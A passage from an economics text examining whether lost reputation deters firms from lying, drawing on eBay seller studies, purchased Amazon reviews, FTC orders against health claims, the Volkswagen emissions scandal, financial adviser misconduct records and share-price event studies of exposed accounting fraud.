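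Buyers were willing to pay more for lots sold under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price. This is a price premium of the kind Shapiro describes, and it suggests roughly how much a seller would lose by abandoning an exposed name. Suppose a seller takes the full price of one lot, sends something worthless, and starts again under a new name. If each later sale brings in 8.1% less, the fraud is unprofitable only if the seller expects to make at least 13 more sales, even ignoring interest. A full-time dealer makes that many in days, but somebody clearing out an attic may never do so. Even for the dealer, the loss ends once the new name becomes established.

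A second experiment compared new seller names with and without negative feedback. One or two complaints did not measurably reduce what buyers would pay. Buyers may already have distrusted all newcomers, as Friedman and Resnick's theory suggests they should, and so had little trust left to lose. They may also have missed the complaints, because eBay at the time automatically displayed only a seller's positive ratings minus the negative ones, and buyers had to click to see the two separately.

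The dealer in the previous experiment did not cheat anybody, so that experiment measures the value of a reputation, not whether it keeps sellers honest. In a study published in 2006, Ginger Jin and Andrew Kato tested sellers' claims directly by buying ungraded trading cards on eBay and sending them to a professional grader. Buyers paid more for cards whose sellers claimed very high quality, but those cards were no better than others. Sellers with good ratings were more likely to deal in good faith, but in completed sales their cards were no better than those of other sellers.

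This is hard to reconcile with Kido and Ohtsubo's model, in which buyers trust a claim only as far as the seller's potential loss justifies. At least some of the buyers trusted claims too much. A seller who exaggerates a card's condition may also risk less than one who never sends the card, because a buyer without a grader's training cannot easily prove the exaggeration.

The economist Henry Schneider took a car to repair garages for diagnosis and varied whether the mechanic could expect the customer to return. An early version of his study, cited by Dulleck and colleagues, found unnecessary repairs, neglect of urgent defects, and bills for work that mechanics had not done. In the version published in 2012, the prospect of repeat business did little to improve how mechanics treated customers, as the deterrence condition predicts when the chance of detection is low.

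## Sales data: what sellers lose when a false claim is exposed

Researchers learn which sellers lied when they test them directly, by sending cards to a grader or taking a car to a garage. Ordinary sales records rarely include that information, but they can cover thousands of sellers and show how many customers each one keeps after bad news.

Usually, only part of the fall in profit after exposure deters lying. Suppose a shirt firm earns $1.11 per shirt if it is honest, $11.11 while its lie goes unnoticed, and nothing after exposure. Exposure cuts its profit by $11.11 per shirt, but $10 of this is the gain from the lie. Only the other $1.11 counts as h−b in the deterrence condition. If exposure only returns a firm's profit to what it would have earned honestly, the loss does not deter lying, even if sales fall steeply.

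Who exposed the lie also matters, because sales lost after a regulator announces it are partly a result of law enforcement. A seller whose buyers discovered the lie themselves would have lost those sales even without a legal system.

### What a good record is worth on eBay

Kido and Ohtsubo's data on Pokémon card listings give a rough idea of how much a seller's reputation is worth. The data cover 60,386 sellers who offered cards at fixed prices between June and December 2025. The researchers compared each asking price with the card's market price and scored each seller's reputation using the share of ratings that were positive and the number of positive ratings minus negative ones.

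Only 13.7% of the listings led to a sale, and sellers can ask any price for a card that doesn't sell. Kido and Ohtsubo therefore combined estimates of asking prices with estimates of how likely each card was to sell. Among cards that sold, a one-unit increase in reputation score was associated with a price about 8% higher if the seller had graded the card and about 7% lower if a certifier had.

This difference suggests that certification can weaken the market penalty. A seller whose reputation has suffered may have to accept less for cards they describe themselves, but can pay a certifier to grade the valuable ones and sell those at full price. The profit left after exposure, b, is then higher than in a market without certifiers. Sellers of cheap cards cannot protect themselves this way, because the fee would exceed the drop in price.

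The 8% difference is only indirect evidence of a penalty. The data come from a single point in time, and Kido and Ohtsubo did not check whether the cards matched their descriptions, so the data do not identify any lies or show how buyers reacted to them.

### After the first negative rating

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%.

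A dealer who sells 100 cards a week would sell 453 over the next four weeks if sales grew by 5% a week, but only 326 if they fell by 8% a week. If the dealer makes $5 on each card, the difference is worth about $630. A lie that gains $70 is therefore unprofitable if it has more than an 11% chance of causing a first negative rating, even without counting losses after the first month. Somebody who sells two cards a week would lose only about $13, so even certain detection would not deter them from telling it.

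These losses are much larger than one would expect from the postcard experiment on eBay, where one or two complaints had no measurable effect on price. But those complaints were against new seller names, while the sellers Cabral and Hortacsu studied were losing a clean record. Cabral and Hortacsu also measured how much sellers sold, which can fall even if the remaining buyers pay the same as before.

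The next negative ratings arrived 25% more quickly than the first and had much less effect on sales. Sellers may take less care once they have less reputation to protect, as in Kido and Ohtsubo's model of the low-reputation trap, or buyers may complain more readily about a seller who already has a complaint. In either case, a second lie reduces sales less than the first, so the market penalty is a weaker deterrent for sellers who have already misbehaved.

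Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Lost customers may have driven them out, or they may have already decided to leave and so had less reason to treat buyers well, like the Airbnb hosts who knew that new rules would force them off the platform. Some may also have come back under another name and so lost less than it appears from their old accounts.

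No court or regulator announced these complaints, so the lost sales followed from buyers' own reports. But many negative ratings are about problems other than false claims, such as late parcels, and a seller who is struggling to send parcels on time may lose sales for that reason alone.

### When sellers buy their reviews

A seller who expects bad reviews can offset them with fake good ones. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studies Amazon sellers who used Facebook groups to recruit reviewers, typically refunding the price of the product in return for a five-star review.

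Ratings and sales rose significantly when sellers bought reviews, but the effect disappeared after about a month. When the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased. This suggests that most of the products were poor and that the reviews had misled buyers. Amazon deleted many of the purchased reviews, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared, when the seller had already made the extra sales.

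A seller whose product has 20 honest reviews averaging three stars can raise the average to four by buying 20 five-star reviews. If the next 60 reviews are honest and again average three stars, the rating falls to 3.4, but the buyers who wrote them learned the product's true quality only after paying for it.

Purchased reviews can weaken deterrence by hiding complaints, which reduces the chance of exposure, d, and by helping an exposed seller recover, which raises b. In the shirt example, if d falls from 50% to 25% per period, the smallest h−b that deters a $10 lie doubles from $2.22 to $4.44. Purchased reviews also hurt honest sellers, because buyers who know about the practice have reason to discount every good rating. If a platform deletes a purchased review after three months, it restores the information for later buyers, but the seller keeps most of the original gain. To deter the practice,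 the platform would have to act faster or take back some of the profit.

### Charitable promises on eBay

Buyers who are told that part of the price will go to charity usually never learn whether the seller donated it. In *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes* (2019), Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus studied such promises on eBay in 2005 and 2006. Some sellers used eBay's Giving Works programme, which verified the donation. Others just wrote in the listing that they would donate.

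Listings with unverified promises sold less often, but at higher prices. Such a promise was therefore profitable only if the higher price outweighed the lower chance of a sale. If a promise raises the price by 5%, the seller's average revenue per listing falls when the chance of a sale drops by more than about 5%, for example from 50% to below 47.6%.

The link between unverified promises and fewer sales appeared mainly in the months after Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast in August 2005. The number of sellers making unverified promises rose by 350% in that period, and the number using Giving Works rose by 225%, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Buyers did not shift to unverified listings when verified ones were available, and sellers soon made fewer unverified promises.

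Nobody had exposed these sellers as liars. Buyers seem to have wondered why a seller who really intended to donate had not used the verified programme, and to have become suspicious. Their suspicion had some basis, because Elfenbein and colleagues also found that sellers with unverified promises had significantly lower quality ratings than those with verified ones. However, these ratings measure customer satisfaction, not whether charities received any money.

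When buyers can never check a claim, a verified alternative may therefore discourage lying even if no one detects a lie. It reduces the gain, G, because a claim that buyers ignore earns the seller nothing extra. It also harms honest sellers who gave money without using the programme.

### Health claims that a regulator stopped

In January 2008, Kellogg's began advertising that Frosted Mini-Wheats improved children's attentiveness by nearly 20%, though it had not changed the cereal's recipe. Even parents who served the cereal every morning could not easily tell whether this was true, so the claim concerned a credence attribute in the wider sense.

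In April 2009, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, ordered Kellogg's to stop. *Demand for “Healthy” Products* (Rao and Wang, 2015) used this order and similar ones against three other products to measure how much the claims affected sales. The data covered the purchases of 40,000 to 60,000 American households. The table shows the estimated fall in monthly revenue four months after each order. The last column compares it with the product's average monthly revenue.

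| Product | Claim | Date of order | Fall in monthly revenue | Share of average month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted Mini-Wheats cereal | improves children's attentiveness | April 2009 | $3.51 million | 28% |
| Activia yogurt | relieves irregular digestion | December 2010 | $3.82 million | 12% |
| DanActive yogurt drink | helps people avoid colds and flu | December 2010 | $0.40 million | 16% |
| Airborne supplement | fights colds | August 2008 | $3.63 million | 67% |

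Rao and Wang tried to rule out other explanations. They compared each product with one that similar trends might affect but that buyers would probably not switch to, such as Quaker Oats for the breakfast cereal. None of these comparison products lost a significant share of its market. They also accounted for prices and advertising, and found steeper falls than after earlier dates when nothing had happened. Because fewer shops seemed to stock DanActive, they left out the shops where it had disappeared and found almost the same decline.

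The evidence for Activia is weaker than for the other products. Its competitor Yoplait, which the FTC had not accused, lost even more of its market share. Rao and Wang suggest that distrust of Activia may have spread to Yoplait because the two attract similar customers. But Chobani, another yogurt brand, was gaining popularity at the time, so some of Activia's customers might have left even without the order.

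Rao and Wang know when Kellogg's began making the false claim about Frosted Mini-Wheats, so they can compare sales after the order with sales before the claim. The cereal's market share rose while Kellogg's made the claim and fell after the order, but it took until about September 2010, 17 months after the order, to return to its level before the claim. Kellogg's therefore kept part of its gain for more than a year after the news broke. If that earlier level is a fair guide to what Kellogg's would have sold honestly, the fall of $3.51 million a month only removed the gain from lying and added no further penalty. In the deterrence condition, b was at least as large as h, so lost customers provided no deterrence.

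Rao and Wang estimate that the claim brought in $105 million of extra revenue over 32 months. Kellogg's later agreed to a $4 million fund to settle a lawsuit by customers. The settlement would have wiped out the gain only if the company made less than 4 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. The estimate assumes that the claim caused the whole rise in market share. If the claim caused only a quarter of the rise, a profit of 16 cents per extra dollar would still have covered the settlement.

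The other three products had carried their claims since launch, so there are no earlier sales from which to estimate what they would have earned without the claims. Airborne lost two-thirds of an average month's revenue, but its sales might have been just as low if it had never made the false claim.

Buyers could have reacted to the news that the claim was false or to the claim's disappearance from boxes and advertisements, and Rao and Wang measure both effects together. The timing doesn't clearly separate them either. Kellogg's had stopped showing the two television advertisements named by the FTC before the order, but boxes with the claim were probably still in shops. News agencies reported the order on the day it was issued.

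Households that had never bought Frosted Mini-Wheats before the claim reduced their purchases most, while loyal customers changed little. The other brands attracted fewer new customers after the orders and lost regular ones more slowly. People who had come for the health benefit probably lost their reason to buy, while people who liked the taste did not. If buyers had mainly wanted to punish the seller for lying, regular customers would have had as much reason to leave as new ones.

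Rao (2018), in *Deceptive Claims using Fake News Advertising*, studied what happened after the FTC shut down advertisements disguised as news reports for products such as acai "cleanses" and teeth whiteners, while the sellers' websites stayed open. Consumer interest in the products declined, although some people reached them through regular advertisements instead. This supports the view that removing a deceptive claim can reduce sales even if customers who have already heard it do not turn against the seller.

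In all these cases the official action came first. Nothing in the evidence suggests that ordinary buyers would soon have discovered the lies themselves, and Frosted Mini-Wheats was still gaining customers when the FTC intervened. Without an investigation, Kellogg's might have kept its extra sales for much longer.

### Volkswagen and other German cars

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that reduced their emissions during official tests but not on the road. Almost no buyer could measure a car's emissions, so the customers Volkswagen then lost were reacting to the agency's finding.

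Volkswagen's sales are a poor measure of that reaction because the company stopped selling the affected diesel cars in the United States, so some customers who wanted one could not buy it. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) instead studied the other German car makers, which could continue selling. They compared how manufacturers' sales changed after the scandal and estimated how much less buyers valued the other German makers' cars.

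The value buyers placed on the other German makers' cars fell by an average of $2,057, and as a result these makers' annual sales were 34.6% lower than they would have been without the scandal. This is a large effect for firms that the announcement did not accuse. Buyers may have thought that these firms used similar technology or faced the same temptation to cheat, or the scandal may have damaged their general belief in the quality of German engineering.

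Carriquiry and Babcock model a similar problem, in which two processors share a reputation and buyers cannot tell them apart. Every car carries its maker's badge, yet some of the loss still fell on other firms. A brand name therefore does not guarantee that buyers will penalize only the firm that lied.

This affects how much other firms gain by exposing a lie. An American or Japanese manufacturer could hope to win Volkswagen's former customers, but a German one would also risk losing its own. The firms best placed to understand a competitor's technology may then have the strongest reason to keep quiet. But they also have a reason to agree on stricter checks before anyone lies, because each can lose customers when another is dishonest.

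A fine can reflect harm that the market penalty leaves out. A car maker deciding whether to lie has no financial reason to consider the sales its competitors would lose, and it may even gain some of their customers if buyers do not find out. To make the car maker pay for all the harm, regulators would have to count its competitors' lost sales as well as the harm to its customers and to people who breathe the exhaust.

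### Financial advisers with misconduct records

Customers of a dishonest financial adviser may lose their savings before they discover anything is wrong. In the United States, the industry's own regulator, FINRA, publishes advisers' employment histories and disciplinary records in a public database called BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses these records to follow advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%.

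*The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts job turnover among advisers after misconduct at 48% a year, compared with about 19% among advisers without recent misconduct. Misconduct therefore accounts for only around 29 of the 48 departures among every 100 offenders. Firms are more likely to dismiss advisers whose misconduct was expensive or especially serious, such as fraud or forgery.

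The trade association NAPA reports that 44% of the advisers who leave find another job in financial services within a year. It also reports that those who lose their jobs face longer unemployment, move to less reputable firms and earn 10% less. Out of 100 offenders, 52 keep their jobs and about 21 find new ones in the industry. The total of about 73 is close to NBER's figure of roughly 75% still working in the industry the following year.

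An adviser whose annual pay falls by 10% from $100,000 loses $10,000 a year. With δ at 0.9, those losses are worth $90,000 on the day of exposure, not counting time out of work. If only one case of misconduct in ten is exposed, the prospect of lower pay deters a single gain of up to $9,000. An adviser who manages millions of dollars for clients could be tempted by a much larger gain.

Employers impose these penalties, and customers influence them only indirectly. A firm may dismiss an adviser because it fears losing clients or because it fears the regulator. The records combine customer complaints with disciplinary action, so they do not distinguish what customers discovered from what an official body found. Not every offence is a false claim, although an adviser who hides a product's risks can cause the same kind of complaint.

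Misconduct records could help clients choose an adviser, since advisers with past misconduct are five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and about a third of those with a record have offended more than once. But PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* notes that unsophisticated investors do not know this information exists. A public finding may therefore not drive many customers away if most of them never hear of it. The order against Kellogg's reached many more people because news agencies and national newspapers reported it.

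Differences in whether clients check the register may explain why dishonest firms survive alongside honest ones. Egan and colleagues find that some firms "specialize" in misconduct and cater to unsophisticated customers. A firm whose clients check the register has good reason to dismiss an offender, but one whose clients never do can hire the same person, perhaps at a lower salary, and lose very little business.

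## Share-price studies of exposed fraud

A lie may reduce a seller's profits for years after it is exposed, but sales records usually show only the losses in the first months. A company's share price reflects all the future profits investors expect, so the fall in the price when a fraud comes to light can serve as an estimate of the whole loss, although lost customers are only one of its causes.

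### The residual method

An event study measures how far a firm's share price falls when news breaks, beyond what market movements would explain. Researchers use earlier trading days to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. If it usually moves 1.2% for every 1% change in the market, and the market falls by 1% on the day of the news, a fall of 1.2% would be normal. If the share falls by 9.2%, researchers attribute the abnormal part, the other 8 percentage points, to the news.

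Some of the fall in a company's share price after a fraud is exposed would occur even if every customer stayed. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, give the example of a company whose books correctly show assets of $100. Investors value such companies at 1.5 times their assets, so the shares are worth $150. If managers overstate the assets by $10, the shares rise to $165. When the truth comes out, they drop back to $150, which only corrects the overvaluation.

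Suppose that these amounts are in millions, that the shares actually fall to $110 million, and that investors expect fines and lawsuits to cost $5 million. The residual method attributes whatever is left to lost reputation:

fall in share value − correction of the accounts − expected legal penalties = lost reputation

$55 million − $15 million − $5 million = $35 million

If the method works, this $35 million corresponds to δ(h−b)/(1−δ), the present value of the profit that the firm loses after exposure.

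Karpoff and his co-authors credit the economist Sam Peltzman with pioneering the approach in a 1981 study of how the FTC regulates advertising. They cite the study as evidence that false advertising damages a firm's reputation. But a fall in share value after an FTC charge is ambiguous in the same way as Kellogg's lost cereal sales. Investors may expect customers to distrust the firm, or they may only expect it to sell less without the false claim.

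### False accounts at American companies

Karpoff and his co-authors studied all 585 firms against which American authorities began enforcement actions for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Fines and shareholder lawsuit settlements together averaged only $23.5 million per firm. Regulators fined 47 of the firms, and half of those fines were $890,000 or less.

The losses in share value were much larger. The researchers had enough data to break the loss into parts for 384 firms, whose shares fell by an average of 38% over all the days when news of the fraud or the official response appeared. To estimate how much false accounts had inflated each firm's value, they multiplied its largest write-off in any one year of the enforcement period by its industry's usual ratio of market value to assets.

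| Part of the fall in share value | Total for 384 firms | Per dollar of inflated value |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the accounts | $37.4 billion | $1.00 |
| Fines and lawsuit settlements | $13.6 billion | $0.36 |
| Lost reputation (the residual) | $101.5 billion | $2.71 |
| Whole fall | $152.5 billion | $4.08 |

For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and a further $3.08, nearly all of it through lost reputation. The estimated reputational loss was about 7.5 times the total legal penalties. Among the 194 firms that survived the enforcement process, the reputational loss was larger, at $3.83 per dollar of inflated value.

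These averages give most weight to the largest companies. The mean loss in share value was $397 million, but the median was $21 million. For 78 of the 384 firms, the estimated reputational loss was zero.

Karpoff and John Lott had reached a similar conclusion about corporate fraud in 1993. According to the University of Washington, where Karpoff worked, they found that the affected companies lost an average of $60.8 million in share value, and that legal costs accounted for only 5.5% of the loss. They attributed the rest to lost future sales and higher costs.

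The 2008 study was the first to subtract the part of the share-price fall that corrected for inflated accounts. Without that step, lost reputation would appear to make up 91% of the fall in its sample, instead of 67%. Earlier estimates of 90% or more may therefore include some losses that only returned shares to their proper value.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

The pattern is different for pollution. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999) examined 283 cases involving listed companies from 1980 to 1991. Share values fell by an average of 1.58% when the first press report contained an allegation and by 1.92% when it announced charges or a lawsuit, but hardly changed when it announced a settlement.

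These losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so almost none of the loss could be attributed to reputation. Fines and damages averaged $9.4 million where the researchers could find the amount, and cleanup or compliance costs averaged $60 million.

Karpoff and his co-authors attribute the difference to who is harmed. Defrauded customers can take their business elsewhere. But if an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, the harm falls on fishermen downstream, who have no purchases to withhold. The company's customers have little reason to leave because they receive the same plated metal as before.

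Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly published a larger version of the study in 2005, covering 478 violations up to 2000. A summary by the asset manager Mirova, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, shows how imprecise the residual can be. Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a firm's market value, while the average fall in share value was only 0.62%. The residual was therefore negative, which would imply that polluting improved these firms' reputations. Investors had probably already heard about some cases before the newspaper reported a settlement. Without the cases first reported at settlement, lost reputation made up about 20.5% of the fall, but this was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A 2019 replication with newer cases again found no significant reputational loss.

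*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) compared the two kinds of harm within a single enforcement system. American cases often produce several announcements over several years, so researchers must add up many separate price changes. Between 2001 and 2011, British financial regulators normally announced a case only once they had finished it, and published the fine and any compensation at the same time. Shareholder lawsuits were also practically unknown in Britain. Investors therefore learned of the misconduct and its legal cost in one announcement.

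Armour and his co-authors studied 40 cases, after excluding those in which the news had leaked or other events could have moved the share price. In 26 of them the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage policies or publishing misleading advertisements. In the other 14 it had harmed outsiders, for example by neglecting checks against money laundering.

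| Average share of the firm's market value | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Change attributed to reputation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The small gains in the right-hand column are not statistically significant. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the average fine and about five times fines and compensation together.

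The contrast supports Karpoff's explanation, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Half of the cases involving outsiders were failures to report transactions properly, which investors may have regarded as clerical errors. But the average fine in the outsider cases was a larger share of the firm's value than in the other group, so regulators did not treat them as trivial.

Armour and his co-authors conclude on the economics site VoxEU that legal penalties should be much larger when the victims do not trade with the firm than when they do. This follows if regulators want the same total deterrent in both cases.

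Some false claims about a product fit more than one group. A false claim that a shirt's dye is harmless to rivers deceives the customer but mostly harms people downstream. Most of the firms in the environmental study had spilled, emitted or buried something, and few of the British cases involved advertisements. These studies therefore leave open how customers react when they learn that a firm has lied to them about harm to others. Other German car makers lost sales after the Volkswagen scandal, which suggests that the reaction can be substantial.

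### Do customers leave?

A share price shows only what investors expect to happen. In *Corporate fraud and the value of reputations in the product market*, Johnson, Xie and Yi (2014) studied customers' actual behaviour using yearly records of firms' dealings with their large customers. They found that these customers imposed significant penalties on firms caught committing fraud, and that the firms' performance declined because selling their products became more expensive. The losses investors had predicted also matched the actual fall in revenue.

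This is the best evidence that the residual includes a real loss of business. But large customers are usually companies. They may have staff who follow news about suppliers, whereas a shopper buying a shirt is unlikely to hear that its manufacturer has restated its accounts.

Customers may also leave a company that has hidden losses from its investors because it may go bankrupt, and they would then be unable to get spare parts or warranty repairs. Karpoff and his co-authors count this loss of customers as lost reputation, although it has little to do with trust in the firm's claims. It is a real cost of being caught, but a financially secure firm that lied about a product's quality might not face it.

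The $2.71 covers more than the penalty imposed by customers. Lenders may also charge more, suppliers may refuse credit, and managers may have to spend time on the investigation instead of the business. Since the victims of false accounts are mainly investors, the higher cost of raising money could be a large part of the total. The study does not separate the losses caused by customers from the rest.

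Klein and Leffler's theory of repeat purchase predicts that reputation matters most where quality is hard to specify in a contract, and one result does agree with this. Lost reputation made up a larger share of the fall in value among firms that spent money on research and firms with many intangible assets, such as brands and patents. Both relationships were fairly weak statistically.

### Errors in the residual

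Researchers count any loss they leave out of the other two parts as lost reputation. The correction of the accounts is particularly hard to estimate, because news of fraud can change what investors believe about a firm's future as well as its past.

Suppose a company reports earnings of $11 million a year and investors, expecting growth, value it at 15 times its earnings, or $165 million. They then learn that it earns only $10 million. If they still expected the same growth, they would value it at $150 million. But if they also realise that the business was never growing, they may value it at only ten times its earnings, or $100 million. The company's value then falls by $65 million even if no customers leave. A researcher who assumes that the multiple stays at 15 will attribute $15 million of the fall to the corrected earnings and the other $50 million to lost reputation.

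Karpoff and his co-authors recognised this problem and tested its possible effect. When they raised the ratio of market value to assets by half, the reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. A different method, based on restated earnings, gave a smaller correction and so a larger reputational loss. The true correction would have to be about 3.7 times their estimate to eliminate the reputational loss in their sample. The correction for the company in the example is larger than that, but the estimated reputational loss would be entirely an error only if that company were typical of the sample.

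Other errors make the estimate too low. About half of the 384 firms failed or left the stock market during the enforcement process, and the researchers could not measure later changes in their value. Some of the write-offs they counted as corrections were ordinary business losses unrelated to the fraud.

When a firm has lied to customers, its share price may also include future profit that it could earn only by lying. As with lost sales, losing that profit does not deter lying, but the residual includes it as lost reputation. If investors expected the shirt firm to keep earning $11.11 per shirt, when an honest firm would earn $1.11, about 90% of the fall in its value would be lost profit from lying.

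Armour and his co-authors tested whether share values fell because profitable misconduct had ended, using the 26 cases where firms had wronged customers or investors. If so, firms that clearly made money from their misconduct, such as those that sold unsuitable policies, should have lost more value than firms whose offence brought in no obvious profit, such as failing to protect customers' data. The losses of the two groups did not differ significantly. This is some evidence against the explanation, but a test on 26 cases could easily miss a difference.

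The size of the loss also depends on which cases researchers include. Armour and his co-authors note that Haslem, Hutton and Smith's 2017 study of a large sample of corporate lawsuits found smaller reputational losses than earlier work, and suggest that the sample contained less serious misconduct. An average from major frauds is therefore a poor guide to what a firm would lose over an ordinary exaggeration.

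### Why a large loss does not prove deterrence

In a presentation on research into misconduct, Karpoff called reputation "the primary deterrent" to financial misconduct and consumer fraud, and said legal penalties were the main deterrent to bribery and environmental violations. The share-price studies examine exposed firms, none of which had been deterred, so they support only a narrower claim, that a firm caught defrauding the people it trades with usually loses more through reputation than through legal penalties.

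The 2008 estimates can be used to calculate how likely exposure must be before fraud is a bad bet for shareholders. Suppose they keep each dollar of inflated value if the fraud stays hidden, and lose it along with the average penalties if it does not. Fraud is then unprofitable if

chance of exposure > 1/(1 + penalty per dollar of inflated value).

| Penalties that follow exposure | Amount per inflated dollar | Chance of exposure needed |
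|---|---|---|
| Legal only | $0.36 | 74% |
| Reputational only | $2.71 | 27% |
| Both | $3.08 | 25% |

If the chance of exposure is fixed, lost reputation provides nearly all the deterrence, and abolishing fines and settlements would change little. But legal investigations can also raise the chance of exposure. If that chance is 40% with regulators and compulsory audits and 20% without them, lost reputation alone deters fraud only in the first case.

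Nobody knows how likely a firm that falsifies its accounts is to face enforcement. In a rough comparison by Karpoff and his co-authors, the number of enforcement actions was about 40% of the number of firms that restated their accounts. If half of the restatements were innocent, the figure would be 80%. But neither number includes firms that falsified their accounts and never corrected them or faced enforcement, so the true chance could be far lower.

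Even a high chance of exposure may not deter the managers who decide whether to commit fraud. Shareholders bear the fall in share value, while a manager who falsifies the accounts may collect a bonus or sell shares before anyone finds out. The manager also risks personal penalties, which Karpoff and his co-authors describe as substantial but measure in a separate paper. Comparing the firm's loss with its gain therefore does not show whether the manager would have done better by being honest.

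Studies of exposed firms can also underestimate deterrence, because firms that stay honest may have more to lose than those that commit fraud. Suppose that every firm in an industry could gain $10 million from a fraud that is certain to come out, and that exposure would cost half of the firms $5 million in lost reputation and the other half $50 million. Only the first half would commit the fraud. A researcher who studied the exposed firms would find an average loss of $5 million and might conclude that reputation is too weak to matter, even though it kept half the industry honest.

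It can also be higher, because officials do not choose cases at random. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* cites evidence that the US Securities and Exchange Commission chooses cases partly based on how close a firm is to one of the agency's offices and on the career concerns of the agency's lawyers. If officials also prefer large and shocking cases, the firms they pursue will tend to lose more than others that told similar lies.

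The first news often came from sources other than regulators. Karpoff and his co-authors identified an announcement that prompted the official investigation for 371 of the 585 firms, and in more than half of these cases the company disclosed irregularities in its own accounts. Share prices fell by an average of 25% on the day of such an announcement, compared with 9.6% when officials first disclosed their proceedings, so much of the penalty came before any official finding.

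These disclosures still took place under a legal system that requires listed companies to keep accurate books and punishes those who hide the truth. An admission also makes an investigation more likely, so investors may have been reacting partly to the prospect of legal trouble. In the British sample, the regulator's announcement was usually the first public news of the case.

Both samples come from official cases, so they leave out firms whose frauds came to light without any official action. The studies therefore cannot show how much an exposed firm would lose if no authority took up its case, or how many more firms would lie if they expected no authority to act.
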